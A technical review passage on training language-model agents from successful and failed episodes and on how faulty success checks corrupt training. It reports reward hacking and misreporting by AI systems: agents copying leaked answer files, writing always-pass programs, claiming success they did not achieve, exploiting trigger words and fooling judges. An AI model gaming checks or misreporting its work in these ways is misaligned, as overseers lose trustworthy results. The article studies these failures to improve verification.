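# Learning from failed agent episodes and the risk of rewarding lucky shortcuts

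## How agents learn from successful and failed episodes

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions in an environment such as a website, a set of software tools, or a folder of code. Developers can improve an agent by letting it attempt tasks, recording the attempts, and adjusting the model to act more as it did in successful attempts and less as it did in failed ones. People then don't have to demonstrate every correct action. But developers need some way to judge which attempts succeeded, and the agent learns from those judgments even when they are wrong.

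### One task, two attempts

Many agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022). The model receives an observation from the environment, writes a thought in ordinary language and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. A thought doesn't affect the environment and only adds to the context, the running record that the model reads before each output.

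*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows two attempts at one such task in WebShop, a simulated online shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues built with 1.18 million real Amazon products (*WebShop*, 2022). The instruction was to buy a hair growth treatment "in the color 3pc" for less than 40 dollars (presumably the seller had listed the pack size as a colour). In the first attempt, the agent searched for "hair growth treatment 3pc", opened a three-piece set at $15.99 and bought it, having reasoned that the product was already a three-piece set and needed no further choices. It scored 0.5. In the second attempt, a differently trained agent ran the same search, opened the same product and clicked the "3pcs" option before buying, and it scored 1.0.

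A turn is one output of the model, containing a thought and an action, plus the environment's reply. An episode is the complete attempt, from instruction to purchase. The first episode took three turns and the second took four. The score at the end is an outcome reward because the agent earns no reward before the purchase. The success check is the program that labels the finished episode a success or a failure.

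WebShop's reward is the fraction of the requested attributes, options and price limits that the purchased product meets, multiplied by a factor that penalises the wrong type of product. For example, a request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost under 90 dollars contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and one price limit. An agent that buys the right shoe in the wrong colour therefore scores 3/4. Only a score of 1 counts as success. The product can differ from the one the instruction writer had in mind, and the score does not depend on how the agent found it.

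Five other test environments recur in research on agents. In ALFWorld, which Yao and colleagues also used for ReAct, an agent does household chores in a simulated home by typing commands such as "take paper 2". *WebArena* (2023) provides self-contained copies of realistic websites, with 812 tasks according to *SkillWeaver* (2025), from shopping to managing code repositories. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 real-world questions that take reasoning, web browsing and other tools to answer. In the customer-service tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an agent must follow a company's policy while helping a simulated customer, who in some tasks also operates a phone. *SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 real problem reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, which the agent resolves by editing the code until the project's tests pass.

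### Three ways to train on episodes

The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect successful episodes, often from people or from a stronger model, and raise the probability of every action in them. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

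Here $a_t$ is the agent's output at turn $t$, $s_t$ is everything that came before it, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives that output. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected episodes. The sum covers only the agent's own words, so the model learns to act in the shop rather than to predict the shop's pages.

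Rejection sampling involves sampling many attempts from a model, discarding those that fail the check, and fine-tuning on the rest with the same loss. In the ReAct work, Yao and colleagues used this filter to fine-tune smaller models on 3,000 episodes in which a large model had reached the correct answer to a question by searching Wikipedia. The filter checked only the answers. When the team read 50 of the large model's correct episodes, 6% contained invented facts or reasoning. At that rate, about 180 of the 3,000 training episodes would have had the same flaw, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate.

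Imitation makes no use of failures. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does. Its original data were pairs of chatbot answers with a human verdict on which was better. For agents, Song and colleagues put whole episodes in place of the answers and let the final reward pick the winner, a method they call exploration-based trajectory optimization. The DPO loss is built from log ratios. The log ratio of a text $y$ compares its probability under $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, with its probability under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both given the same instruction: $\rho(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. The loss is then

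$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w)-\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred text (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected text (the loser) and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all the collected pairs. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood before DPO began. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

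The formula comes from the reinforcement-learning problem of maximising reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of the model's distance from the reference. The ideal solution multiplies the reference probability of each text by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the text's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the instruction. Rafailov and colleagues put this into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one text to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. The instruction term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the loss above and removes the need for a separate reward model.

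Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the value that Song and colleagues chose for WebShop. Before any update, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the successful episode has a log ratio of $+2$, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference, and the failed one has $-3$, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. The difference in the bracket is $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.474$. Log ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ would give the same loss, because it depends only on the gap between them. The loss can therefore fall even when both episodes become less probable, as long as the failed one's log ratio falls more.

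Each training step pushes the preferred text's probability up and the rejected text's down with equal weight. This weight shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Leaving out the constant $\beta$, it falls from 0.5 at the start of the worked case to about 0.38 at the end. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly therefore have the most influence on training. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

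An episode's log probability is a sum over its turns, so training against a failed episode pushes down the probability of every turn, including the sensible ones. Contrasting it with a successful episode reduces this effect where the two overlap. When the two hair-treatment attempts are used as a training pair, their first turns are identical, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. Their second turns make the same click after different thoughts, so the pushes cancel only in part. Most of the remaining push falls where the attempts diverge, with one buying at once and the other clicking "3pcs" first. This pair is a favourable case, because two attempts that began with different searches would share nothing, and the failed one's search would be pushed down along with everything after it.

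SFT and DPO can both run on a fixed collection of episodes. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the current model keeps producing new episodes, and each round of rewards changes the model that produces the next round. A typical update uses the advantage, which is the difference between the reward an action led to and the reward the model usually gets from the same position. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Li and colleagues describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the recent recipe for agents, and they name two drawbacks of the second stage: it needs full episodes throughout training, and the reward comes late and gives little information about any single turn.

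The WebShop experiments of Yao and colleagues include an early, small-scale example of training that raised the average reward but made agents worse at part of the task. After the agents had learned to imitate human shoppers, online RL raised their average score, which was the training objective, from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100. The rate of complete success stayed about flat (29.1% before, 28.7% after), and episodes became roughly half as long. The agents' score for choosing the requested options, the step that the first hair-treatment shopper missed, fell from 45.2 to 38.9.

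### Four kinds of episode behind two labels

A success check sorts episodes into two piles, and training treats each pile as if it were uniform. Neither is.

In a sound success, the agent completes the task through correct reasoning. On the shopping task, it would find the three-piece set, check that $15.99 is within the $40 limit, select the option and buy. The agent in the published success does nearly the same, but it compares the price with $50, as the failed agent also does. This mistake did not affect the outcome because the set was well under $40, but the same reasoning would have accepted a set at $45.

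The published episode is therefore a mild case of lucky success, because the result is correct but the process behind it is weak. In WebShop, Yao and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a fixed rule that pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It succeeded on 9.6% of tasks, compared with 59.6% for expert human shoppers. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied lucky successes by coding agents in *AgentLens*. They scored 1,136 passing runs on a human-validated part of SWE-bench and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, broke and repaired its own work, skipped verification or worked in a disordered sequence. The share depends on the quality-score cutoff they chose, and it ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. They point out that collections of training episodes commonly filter on passing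 alone, and so treat all passing runs as equally good examples.

A false pass is worse, because the agent has not done the task. WebShop takes its product attributes from phrases in titles and descriptions. Suppose a seller adds the words "hair growth" to the listing of an ordinary three-piece shampoo set. An agent that bought it could earn full marks and leave the customer with the wrong product. If training then taught the agent to seek out padded listings, the accident would become an exploit, meaning behaviour that earns the reward through a flaw in the check. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cabinets.

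Some successful customer service episodes are hard to classify. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls an episode a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct final state but breaks a required procedure or fails the user in some other way. About 27% of GPT-5's successes and more than three quarters of a Mistral model's were corrupt. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, including agents that wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the system's protocol forbids. Whether such runs are false passes depends on whether the rules are part of the task. An agent that skips a mandatory confirmation has not done what the company asked. Combining a message with a tool call seems more like a minor lapse, and counting the two together overstates how often an agent fails the customer.

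Failed episodes can also contain good actions. In the hair-treatment attempt that scored 0.5, the agent searched well and found the right product, and went wrong only when it bought the product without selecting the option. Li and colleagues object to whole-episode labels because these labels penalise reasonable actions in failures and reinforce poor ones in successes. Song and colleagues concede that their method treats the agent as if it had gone wrong from the first action, and add that most environments don't show where the error began. Some failures contain no error. In the hand-read sample from the ReAct work, 29% of the episodes marked wrong had the right answer, but worded differently from the stored one.

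### The task or the check

If an agent buys the first search result without checking it and fails nine times in ten, rejection sampling discards those failures. This makes the habit rarer in the training data, but the agent still learns to copy the lucky successes. Contrastive methods such as DPO can also learn from the failures. Over many pairs, blind buying will appear far more often in the rejected attempts than in the preferred ones, so DPO will make it less likely. This protects against rewarding luck, provided that the training data includes the failures the habit causes.

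The same arithmetic does not protect against a padded listing that passes every time. Such a listing never appears among the failures, so every pair that contains it pushes the agent towards it, sometimes over an honest attempt that missed one option. Contrasting successes with failures teaches the agent to pass the check, which matches learning the task when the check is right. Random errors in the check mostly add noise and slow learning. Errors that an agent can reproduce are more dangerous because training can consistently reinforce them. Experiments are needed to establish how often real agents find such errors.

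## Deciding which episodes succeeded

Every later stage of training uses the success check's labels without rechecking them. Developers use four main kinds of check, which make different mistakes because they are based on different evidence.

### What each kind of check can miss

The simplest kind compares the agent's final answer, or the final state of a website or database, with a stored one. It is cheap and always gives the same verdict, but its author has to foresee every acceptable result. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, give the example of a WebArena task that asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence, naming Acadia National Park, failed because the rule accepted only the park's name on its own. On live websites such rules also break when a page or its address changes, as Xue, Qi and colleagues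 (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?*

Coding tasks usually come with unit tests, small programs that run the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones. Correct code passes however the agent wrote it, but so does wrong code that gives the right results on the cases tested. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty checks, cites an audit in which an automated attacker got a known-wrong patch past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench tasks. When a language model was used to repair the tests, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

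A model judge is a language model that reads the instruction and a record of the episode, usually screenshots and a list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can do this without rules written for each task, but it may accept the agent's account of what happened even when that account is wrong. In one episode that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the right box in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had made the purchase.

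Judges also differ in how much of the episode they are given. A judge given only the last screenshot misses earlier steps, but including every screenshot can exceed the model's input limit. Xue and colleagues built WebJudge to avoid both problems. A model lists the requirements in the instruction, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones. It then decides whether the episode succeeded, using the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge leaves out the agent's closing message because it can contain invented claims.

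Screenshots don't show the contents of a saved file that the agent never reopened, so *VeriCUA*, a system by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), inspects the live environment after the agent has finished. A judge model writes a list of conditions and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, then clicks through the applications to settle the unresolved ones, in at most two rounds. The probe's clicks can change the state it is inspecting, and the judge may request more checks than it needs. When the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, a single slide without notes was enough to establish failure, but GPT-5.4 asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict.

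### How a small error rate contaminates the successes

Let $p$ be the share of episodes that truly succeed, $f$ the probability that the check accepts a failed episode, and $g$ the probability that it rejects a successful one. The accepted pile then contains false passes in proportion $f(1-p)$ and real successes in proportion $(1-g)p$, so the wrong share of accepted episodes is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+(1-g)p}$$

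Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of episodes, and the check accepts 5% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. Out of 1,000 episodes, 900 fail, and 45 of those pass the check. The other 100 succeed, and 90 of those pass. One third of the accepted episodes (45 out of 135) are wrong, even though the check labels 94.5% of all episodes correctly. This happens because failures outnumber successes nine to one, so even a small fraction of them is a large share of the accepted episodes.

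The table uses the same two error rates and varies the agent's true success rate. The last column gives the share of preference pairs in which a real success is preferred to a real failure, if developers form each pair by drawing one accepted and one rejected attempt at random.

| True success rate | Failures among accepted | Successes among rejected | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 0.2% | 27% |
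| 10% | 33% | 1.2% | 66% |
| 30% | 11% | 4.3% | 85% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 30% | 69% |

At a success rate of 10%, nearly all the incorrect pairs contrast two failures, one of which the check wrongly passed. DPO then trains the model towards whatever distinguishes that failure from the other, which does lasting harm mainly when the false passes have something in common. At 80%, the main problem is successes that the check wrongly fails. About 29% of pairs contrast two real successes, and training makes a good attempt less likely, perhaps one whose answer was worded unexpectedly. Pairs in which a failure is preferred to a success stay below 1% throughout.

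The formula applies to each task separately. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts overall may almost never succeed on some tasks, and on a task it cannot do at all, every accepted episode is a false pass. If $f$ stays the same, improving the agent lowers the share of false passes among its accepted episodes, but that share remains highest on the hardest tasks.

### How accurate current checks are

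Lù and colleagues measured how often model judges accept failed episodes. They collected 1,302 episodes from agents built on four language models, working on five sets of web tasks, and had six experts label them. When two experts labelled the same episode, they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time. The team scored 12 model judges on precision, the share of accepted episodes that the experts also considered successful. The best judge, which used GPT-4o, scored 69.8% and the worst scored 52.5%, so between 30% and 48% of the episodes each judge accepted were failures by the experts' labels.

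The benchmarks' own rules had higher precision (83.8%) but recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. These errors distort both the agents' scores and comparisons between agents. On WebArena, the rules ranked an agent using Qwen2.5-VL above one using GPT-4o, whereas the experts put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead. The rules would still be the safer choice for imitation training, which uses only accepted episodes, because a smaller share of what they accept is wrong, but they would discard almost half of the successful episodes.

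Xue and colleagues report that WebJudge agrees with people on about 85% of episodes and that its estimates of agents' success rates are off by 3.8 points on average. Neither figure measures what share of the accepted episodes are false passes. The check in the worked example would do better on both measures, with 94.5% agreement and an estimated success rate of 13.5% against a true rate of 10%, but a third of the episodes it accepts are false passes. Missed successes partly offset these in the estimated success rate, but the false passes remain in the training data.

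Later measurements suggest that WebJudge's false passes are common. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested it on two new sets of human-labelled web episodes. It accepted 22% of the failures in the first set (140 episodes) and 40% in the second (106 episodes). Replacing the model behind it with the newer GPT-5.2 lowered the 22% to 7%, but raised the share of real successes it rejected from 33% to 57%.

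The team's own Universal Verifier writes separate criteria for each task and picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It accepted only 1% of failures on the first set and 8% on the second, though it also rejected about a third of successes. Its developers tuned it on the first set, so 8% is the safer estimate. At that rate, if an agent succeeds 10% of the time, about half of its accepted episodes would still be failures.

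All these figures depend on whose definition of success is used. When Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 episodes that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful, they judged 8 of them to be failures under their own guidelines.

In the VeriCUA experiments, Wang and colleagues tested how much it helps a judge to look beyond the screenshots. They compared judges built on the same small model and treated the result of each task's own checking program as correct. They used 414 episodes from OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and 100 from WebArena-Verified, a revised set of website tasks.

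| Judge | OSWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges that see only screenshots | 62–72% | 51–58% |
| Judge with a probe, before training | 73.7% | 61.5% |
| Judge with a probe, after training on OSWorld | 82.0% | 62.8% |

The screenshot judges have different designs, so probing may not explain their whole disadvantage. Training the judge to choose its checks added eight points on OSWorld but hardly anything on the unfamiliar websites, where its 62.8% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, reached 58.5% there with the same probe and no training. The better labels were useful in the desktop setting, where training an agent on the judge's verdicts raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts by 3.2 points, and by 5.4 points on held-out tasks that involve several applications.

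### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

Error rates like these need not ruin training. If errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the episode truly succeeded, then a failure earns an average reward of $f$ and a success earns $1-g$. The gap between them is

$$J = 1-f-g$$

In the worked example the averages are 0.05 and 0.90, so $J$ is 0.85. Online RL compares attempts with one another, so it depends on this gap, and real successes keep 85% of the lead they would have under a perfect check. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case mathematically and finds that learning continues as long as $J$ is positive, stalls at zero and reverses when $J$ is negative. Imitation is more vulnerable to the check's mistakes because it trains only on accepted episodes, a third of which are wrong. A method that also learns from rejected attempts is less vulnerable, because the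 check rejects the same failed behaviour 19 times out of 20.

Some models learn well even when many rewards are wrong at random. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, so $J$ alone does not predict the outcome.

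Developers who know the error rates can also correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this with a judge that reads screenshots. One such correction, which follows from the averages above, replaces each reward $r$ with $(r-f)/J$, so that on average failures receive 0 and successes receive 1. But in the worked example, every accepted episode receives the same corrected reward, about 1.12, whether it was a real success or a false pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested such corrections against false passes that a model can learn to produce.

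Such false passes come from systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the output such as its format or a particular word. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced these errors by training small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a check that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct check, levelled off at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

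The two words had different effects because the model tended to follow each with a different kind of answer. "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary worked solution, so the model kept doing the sums properly. Soon almost every attempt passed, which left no difference between attempts to learn from, and progress stopped. "Python" led the model to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. Rewarding the word therefore also rewarded inventing results, and the model lost its ability to do the sums.

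Egashira and colleagues trace the outcome to two quantities. One is how often the model already produces the trigger before training. The other, which they call the conditional advantage, is how much better or worse than average the answers containing the trigger really are:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\,\big|\,y\text{ contains }t\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$ under a correct check, and $C(t)$ is its average over the answers that contain the trigger $t$. Frequent triggers led to collapse when $C$ was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ faded because correct answers were a more reliable source of reward. Rare triggers with a positive $C$ spread along with the correct answers they accompanied. The trigger also has to raise the model's reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a trigger that made answers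 pass only half the time.

A low error rate at the start of training is therefore little assurance that training will go well. In another version of the experiment, the check accepted answers that were close to the correct one. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer halved the range of wrong answers that passed and lowered the initial error rate, but the final results were worse, apparently because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low. Rejecting correct answers did less damage than accepting wrong ones. Even a check that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and another learned to confuse the language detector.

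The share of credit awarded wrongly can also grow during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with a judge awarding credit for each item on a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they examined the items that had newly earned the model credit. Under a weak judge, the share of these items that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Under a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. An audit of the weak judge before training would have missed most of that increase.

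These experiments all involved single answers rather than multi-turn agent episodes. Agents can learn such triggers too. During training for *Gaia2* (2026), agents got past a model judge by filling their messages with code-like text. But Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, conclude that researchers have audited the checks used for agents but have not yet studied how those checks affect training.

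### Training with the defective tasks removed

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) started from TMax, a collection of about 14,400 machine-generated tasks for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Each task has an instruction, a set of files and tests. GPT-5.4 read all three parts and labelled each task either clean or with one of seven defects. It labelled only 35.8% clean. The most common defect, at 40.4%, was a test that an agent could pass without doing the task. The other defects were tests that contradicted the instruction, missing files, leaked answers, ambiguous instructions, tasks with nothing difficult to do, and a final category for faults such as tests that crash.

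Some episodes from defective tasks passed when they should have failed, and others failed when they should have passed. One task required the agent to read a scrolling news ticker from a video. Its own attempt had a similarity of 0.368 to the true text, below the required 0.85, so it copied the answer from a file that the task's author had left readable. Another task was to replace a program that compares software versions. The original was broken and reported success on every input the agent tried, so the agent wrote a program that always reports success, and passed. In a third task, an agent correctly computed a probability as 0.664799 but failed because the test's expected value was 0.664815. In a fourth, a text-processing program produced exactly the right output but failed because its source code didn't contain a particular function name.

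The team trained River-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by imitation and then by online RL on about 3,500 screened tasks. For comparison, they ran RL on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from the unscreened collection. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four terminal benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.5 ± 1.1 |
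| RL on unscreened tasks | 17.7 ± 0.7 |
| RL on screened tasks (River-8B) | 19.4 ± 1.2 |

The unscreened tasks accounted for 5.2 of the 6.9 points that River-8B gained, although more than 60% of the collection had a flagged defect, possibly because the defects vary. A leaked answer in one task doesn't help with the next, so many of the errors may act like random noise, though a general habit of searching for answer files could still work across tasks. The remaining 1.7 points are not much larger than the spread between seeds, and the unscreened run scored higher on one of the four benchmarks (23.7 against 23.0).

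Screening out defects was also only one of the differences. The team had removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed on both attempts. The contamination formula suggests this would help by itself, because when real successes are rare, most passes are false. River-8B's training also included a small penalty for repeating nearly identical commands, which raised scores in a separate test.

Some of the screened tasks were also defective. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 120 tasks without seeing the first model's labels. It agreed that 94 of the 105 flagged tasks were defective, but judged only 6 of the 15 unflagged tasks to be clean. River-8B therefore shows the effect of reducing defects, and removing them all might widen the gap.

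Yao, Pang and colleagues found larger differences when they trained four other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the screened tasks and compared them with models that TMax's creators had trained on the full collection. The screened tasks made up less than 30% of the collection, but the gains from RL were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. This comparison is less controlled because the team took the competing scores from the TMax report and changed some of the training set-up. Still, the results make it unlikely that more unscreened tasks would have closed the gap.

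## Training on whole episodes, successful against failed

Once a success check has labelled an agent's attempts, developers can pair successes with failures and train on the difference between them. The simplest way is to treat each episode as one long text and apply the standard DPO loss to each pair.

### Exploration-based trajectory optimization

This approach goes back to exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song and colleagues published in 2024. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert episodes from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The resulting agent then attempted each training task once, and the team compared its score with the expert's. The higher-scoring episode, usually the expert's, became the winner and the other became the loser. The team dropped tasks where the scores were equal.

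The team then trained the agent on these pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of the current agent as the reference model. After training, the agent attempted the tasks again, and the team paired its new failures with the same expert episodes for another round.

The table gives average scores out of 100. "New" tasks differ from the training tasks in some important way. For example, an agent trained to boil water might have to boil lead.

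| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts (SFT) | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT plus the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| SFT, then online RL | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4, without this training | 63.2 | 64.4 | 38.1 |

Adding the agent's own successes hardly helped on the new ScienceWorld tasks, whereas contrasting its failures with expert episodes added 12 points. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model dates from 2023 and the instability of the online RL run is weak evidence about current RL training.

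ETO also depended on a competent starting model. When the team skipped the expert episodes and paired the untrained model's own WebShop attempts with each other, the model's score fell from 17.9 to 12.5, probably because the preferred attempt in a pair only has to score higher than the other, so early in training it is often poor too. Fine-tuning the model on its better attempts instead raised the score to 48.4, and contrastive training after that raised it to 51.2.

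### The same push on every turn

Written out, the log ratio that DPO uses for an episode is a sum over its $T$ turns:

$$\rho(e)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The environment's replies cancel out of the loss because their probabilities are the same whichever model is acting. Each update raises the log probability of every turn in the successful episode and lowers that of every turn in the failed one, all with the same weight. The loss contains no information about which turn decided the outcome.

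Training on whole episodes makes good turns in failed episodes less likely and poor turns in successful ones more likely. These effects cancel where the two episodes share a turn, as in the hair-treatment pair, but longer episodes usually share less. Expert episodes averaged 4.9 turns in WebShop and 14.4 in ScienceWorld. Once two episodes differ early on, even identical later actions follow different histories, so the effects on those actions only partly cancel.

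These harms could accumulate over repeated rounds. In the original experiments, scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and later declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second left the agent below the imitation baseline. The published scores were measured after two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld, before the declines.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer 8-billion-parameter agent on the easiest level of GAIA questions. ETO helped at first, but by the third round the agent scored below the imitation baseline. They attribute the decline to the uniform penalty on failed episodes, which they think made the agent unlearn correct behaviour. Song and colleagues had instead suggested that the agent overfits because every round reuses the same tasks and expert episodes.

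Two methods that train on single turns, including Li and colleagues' own critical step optimization, did not decline by the third round in the same test. This suggests that returning to the same tasks doesn't cause the decline by itself, and favours the uniform-penalty explanation. But the evidence is thin. The reported percentages fit a set of only 39 questions, so ETO's lead over imitation in the main results (51.2% against 46.2%) is about two questions.

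Even a limited run of ETO doesn't reliably beat imitation. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) measured a larger gain on WebShop than originally reported, and *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) found a gain of about three points on WebArena. But *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that, on all three of its datasets, ETO did worse than imitating successful expert episodes.

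| Comparison | Measure | Imitation | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, WebShop | Average score | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| Shi and colleagues, WebShop | Average score | 63.1 | 69.8 |
| Li and colleagues, GAIA (text questions) | Success rate | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| Li and colleagues, XBench-DeepSearch | Success rate | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| Lan and colleagues, WebShop (larger set) | Success rate | 46.4% | 42.0% |
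| Lan and colleagues, ScienceWorld | Success rate | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| Ding, WebArena | Success rate | 17.8% | 21.0% |

The studies used different models, expert episodes and measures, so we can't tell from the table why the results differ. Average scores may overstate ETO's benefit, because an agent can raise its average by partly completing more tasks. But this can't fully explain the difference, since the success rate also rose on GAIA and WebArena.

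### Whether outcomes alone can teach credit

Whole-episode training is easier to defend when there are many pairs of successful and failed episodes, because the updates to turns that are equally common in both roughly cancel. In principle, an agent could therefore learn which turns matter from outcomes alone.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. Let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$, roughly the reward that the best policy can still expect from there, and let $r_t$ be the reward for action $t$. At the optimum,

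$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal trained model. The right-hand side is the action's advantage, or how much it improved the prospects of success. When these terms are added up over a text, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the starting value remains. Two answers to the same instruction share that starting value, so it cancels in the comparison. A model trained only on whole-text preferences can therefore, in theory, hold the correct credit for every token.

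The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that a given set of pairs will lead to it, because many ways of dividing credit among the turns can produce the same totals. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determines how close the learned credit comes to the truth.

Their evidence on credit assignment is a set of examples. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, then inserted errors into a correct summary. In the main example, they changed a job offer of 38k to 250k and an "entry level" position to a "management" one. The trained model's log ratios changed mainly at the inserted errors. This is encouraging, but a summary is a single output whose errors are visible in the text, whereas an agent's bad search may look sensible until the results come back.

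The derivation also assumes that an action fully determines the next state. This holds when a model adds a word to a text, and roughly holds in a simulated shop where the same click always opens the same page. It fails on a live website or with an unpredictable customer. Repeating the algebra with random replies gives

$$\sum_t r_t=V(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

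The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each reply turned out than the agent could have expected. DPO has no such term, so training credits the agent's actions with any luck that helped decide the outcome. Good and bad luck would largely even out over many attempts at the same task, but ETO makes only one attempt per task in each round.

In ETO's pairs, the winners mostly come from experts and the losers from the agent, so any consistent difference in how the two write also separates winners from losers. The model can reduce its loss by learning the expert's phrasing, even if that phrasing doesn't affect success. Pairs in which the same model produced both episodes avoid this problem.

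### Correcting for length

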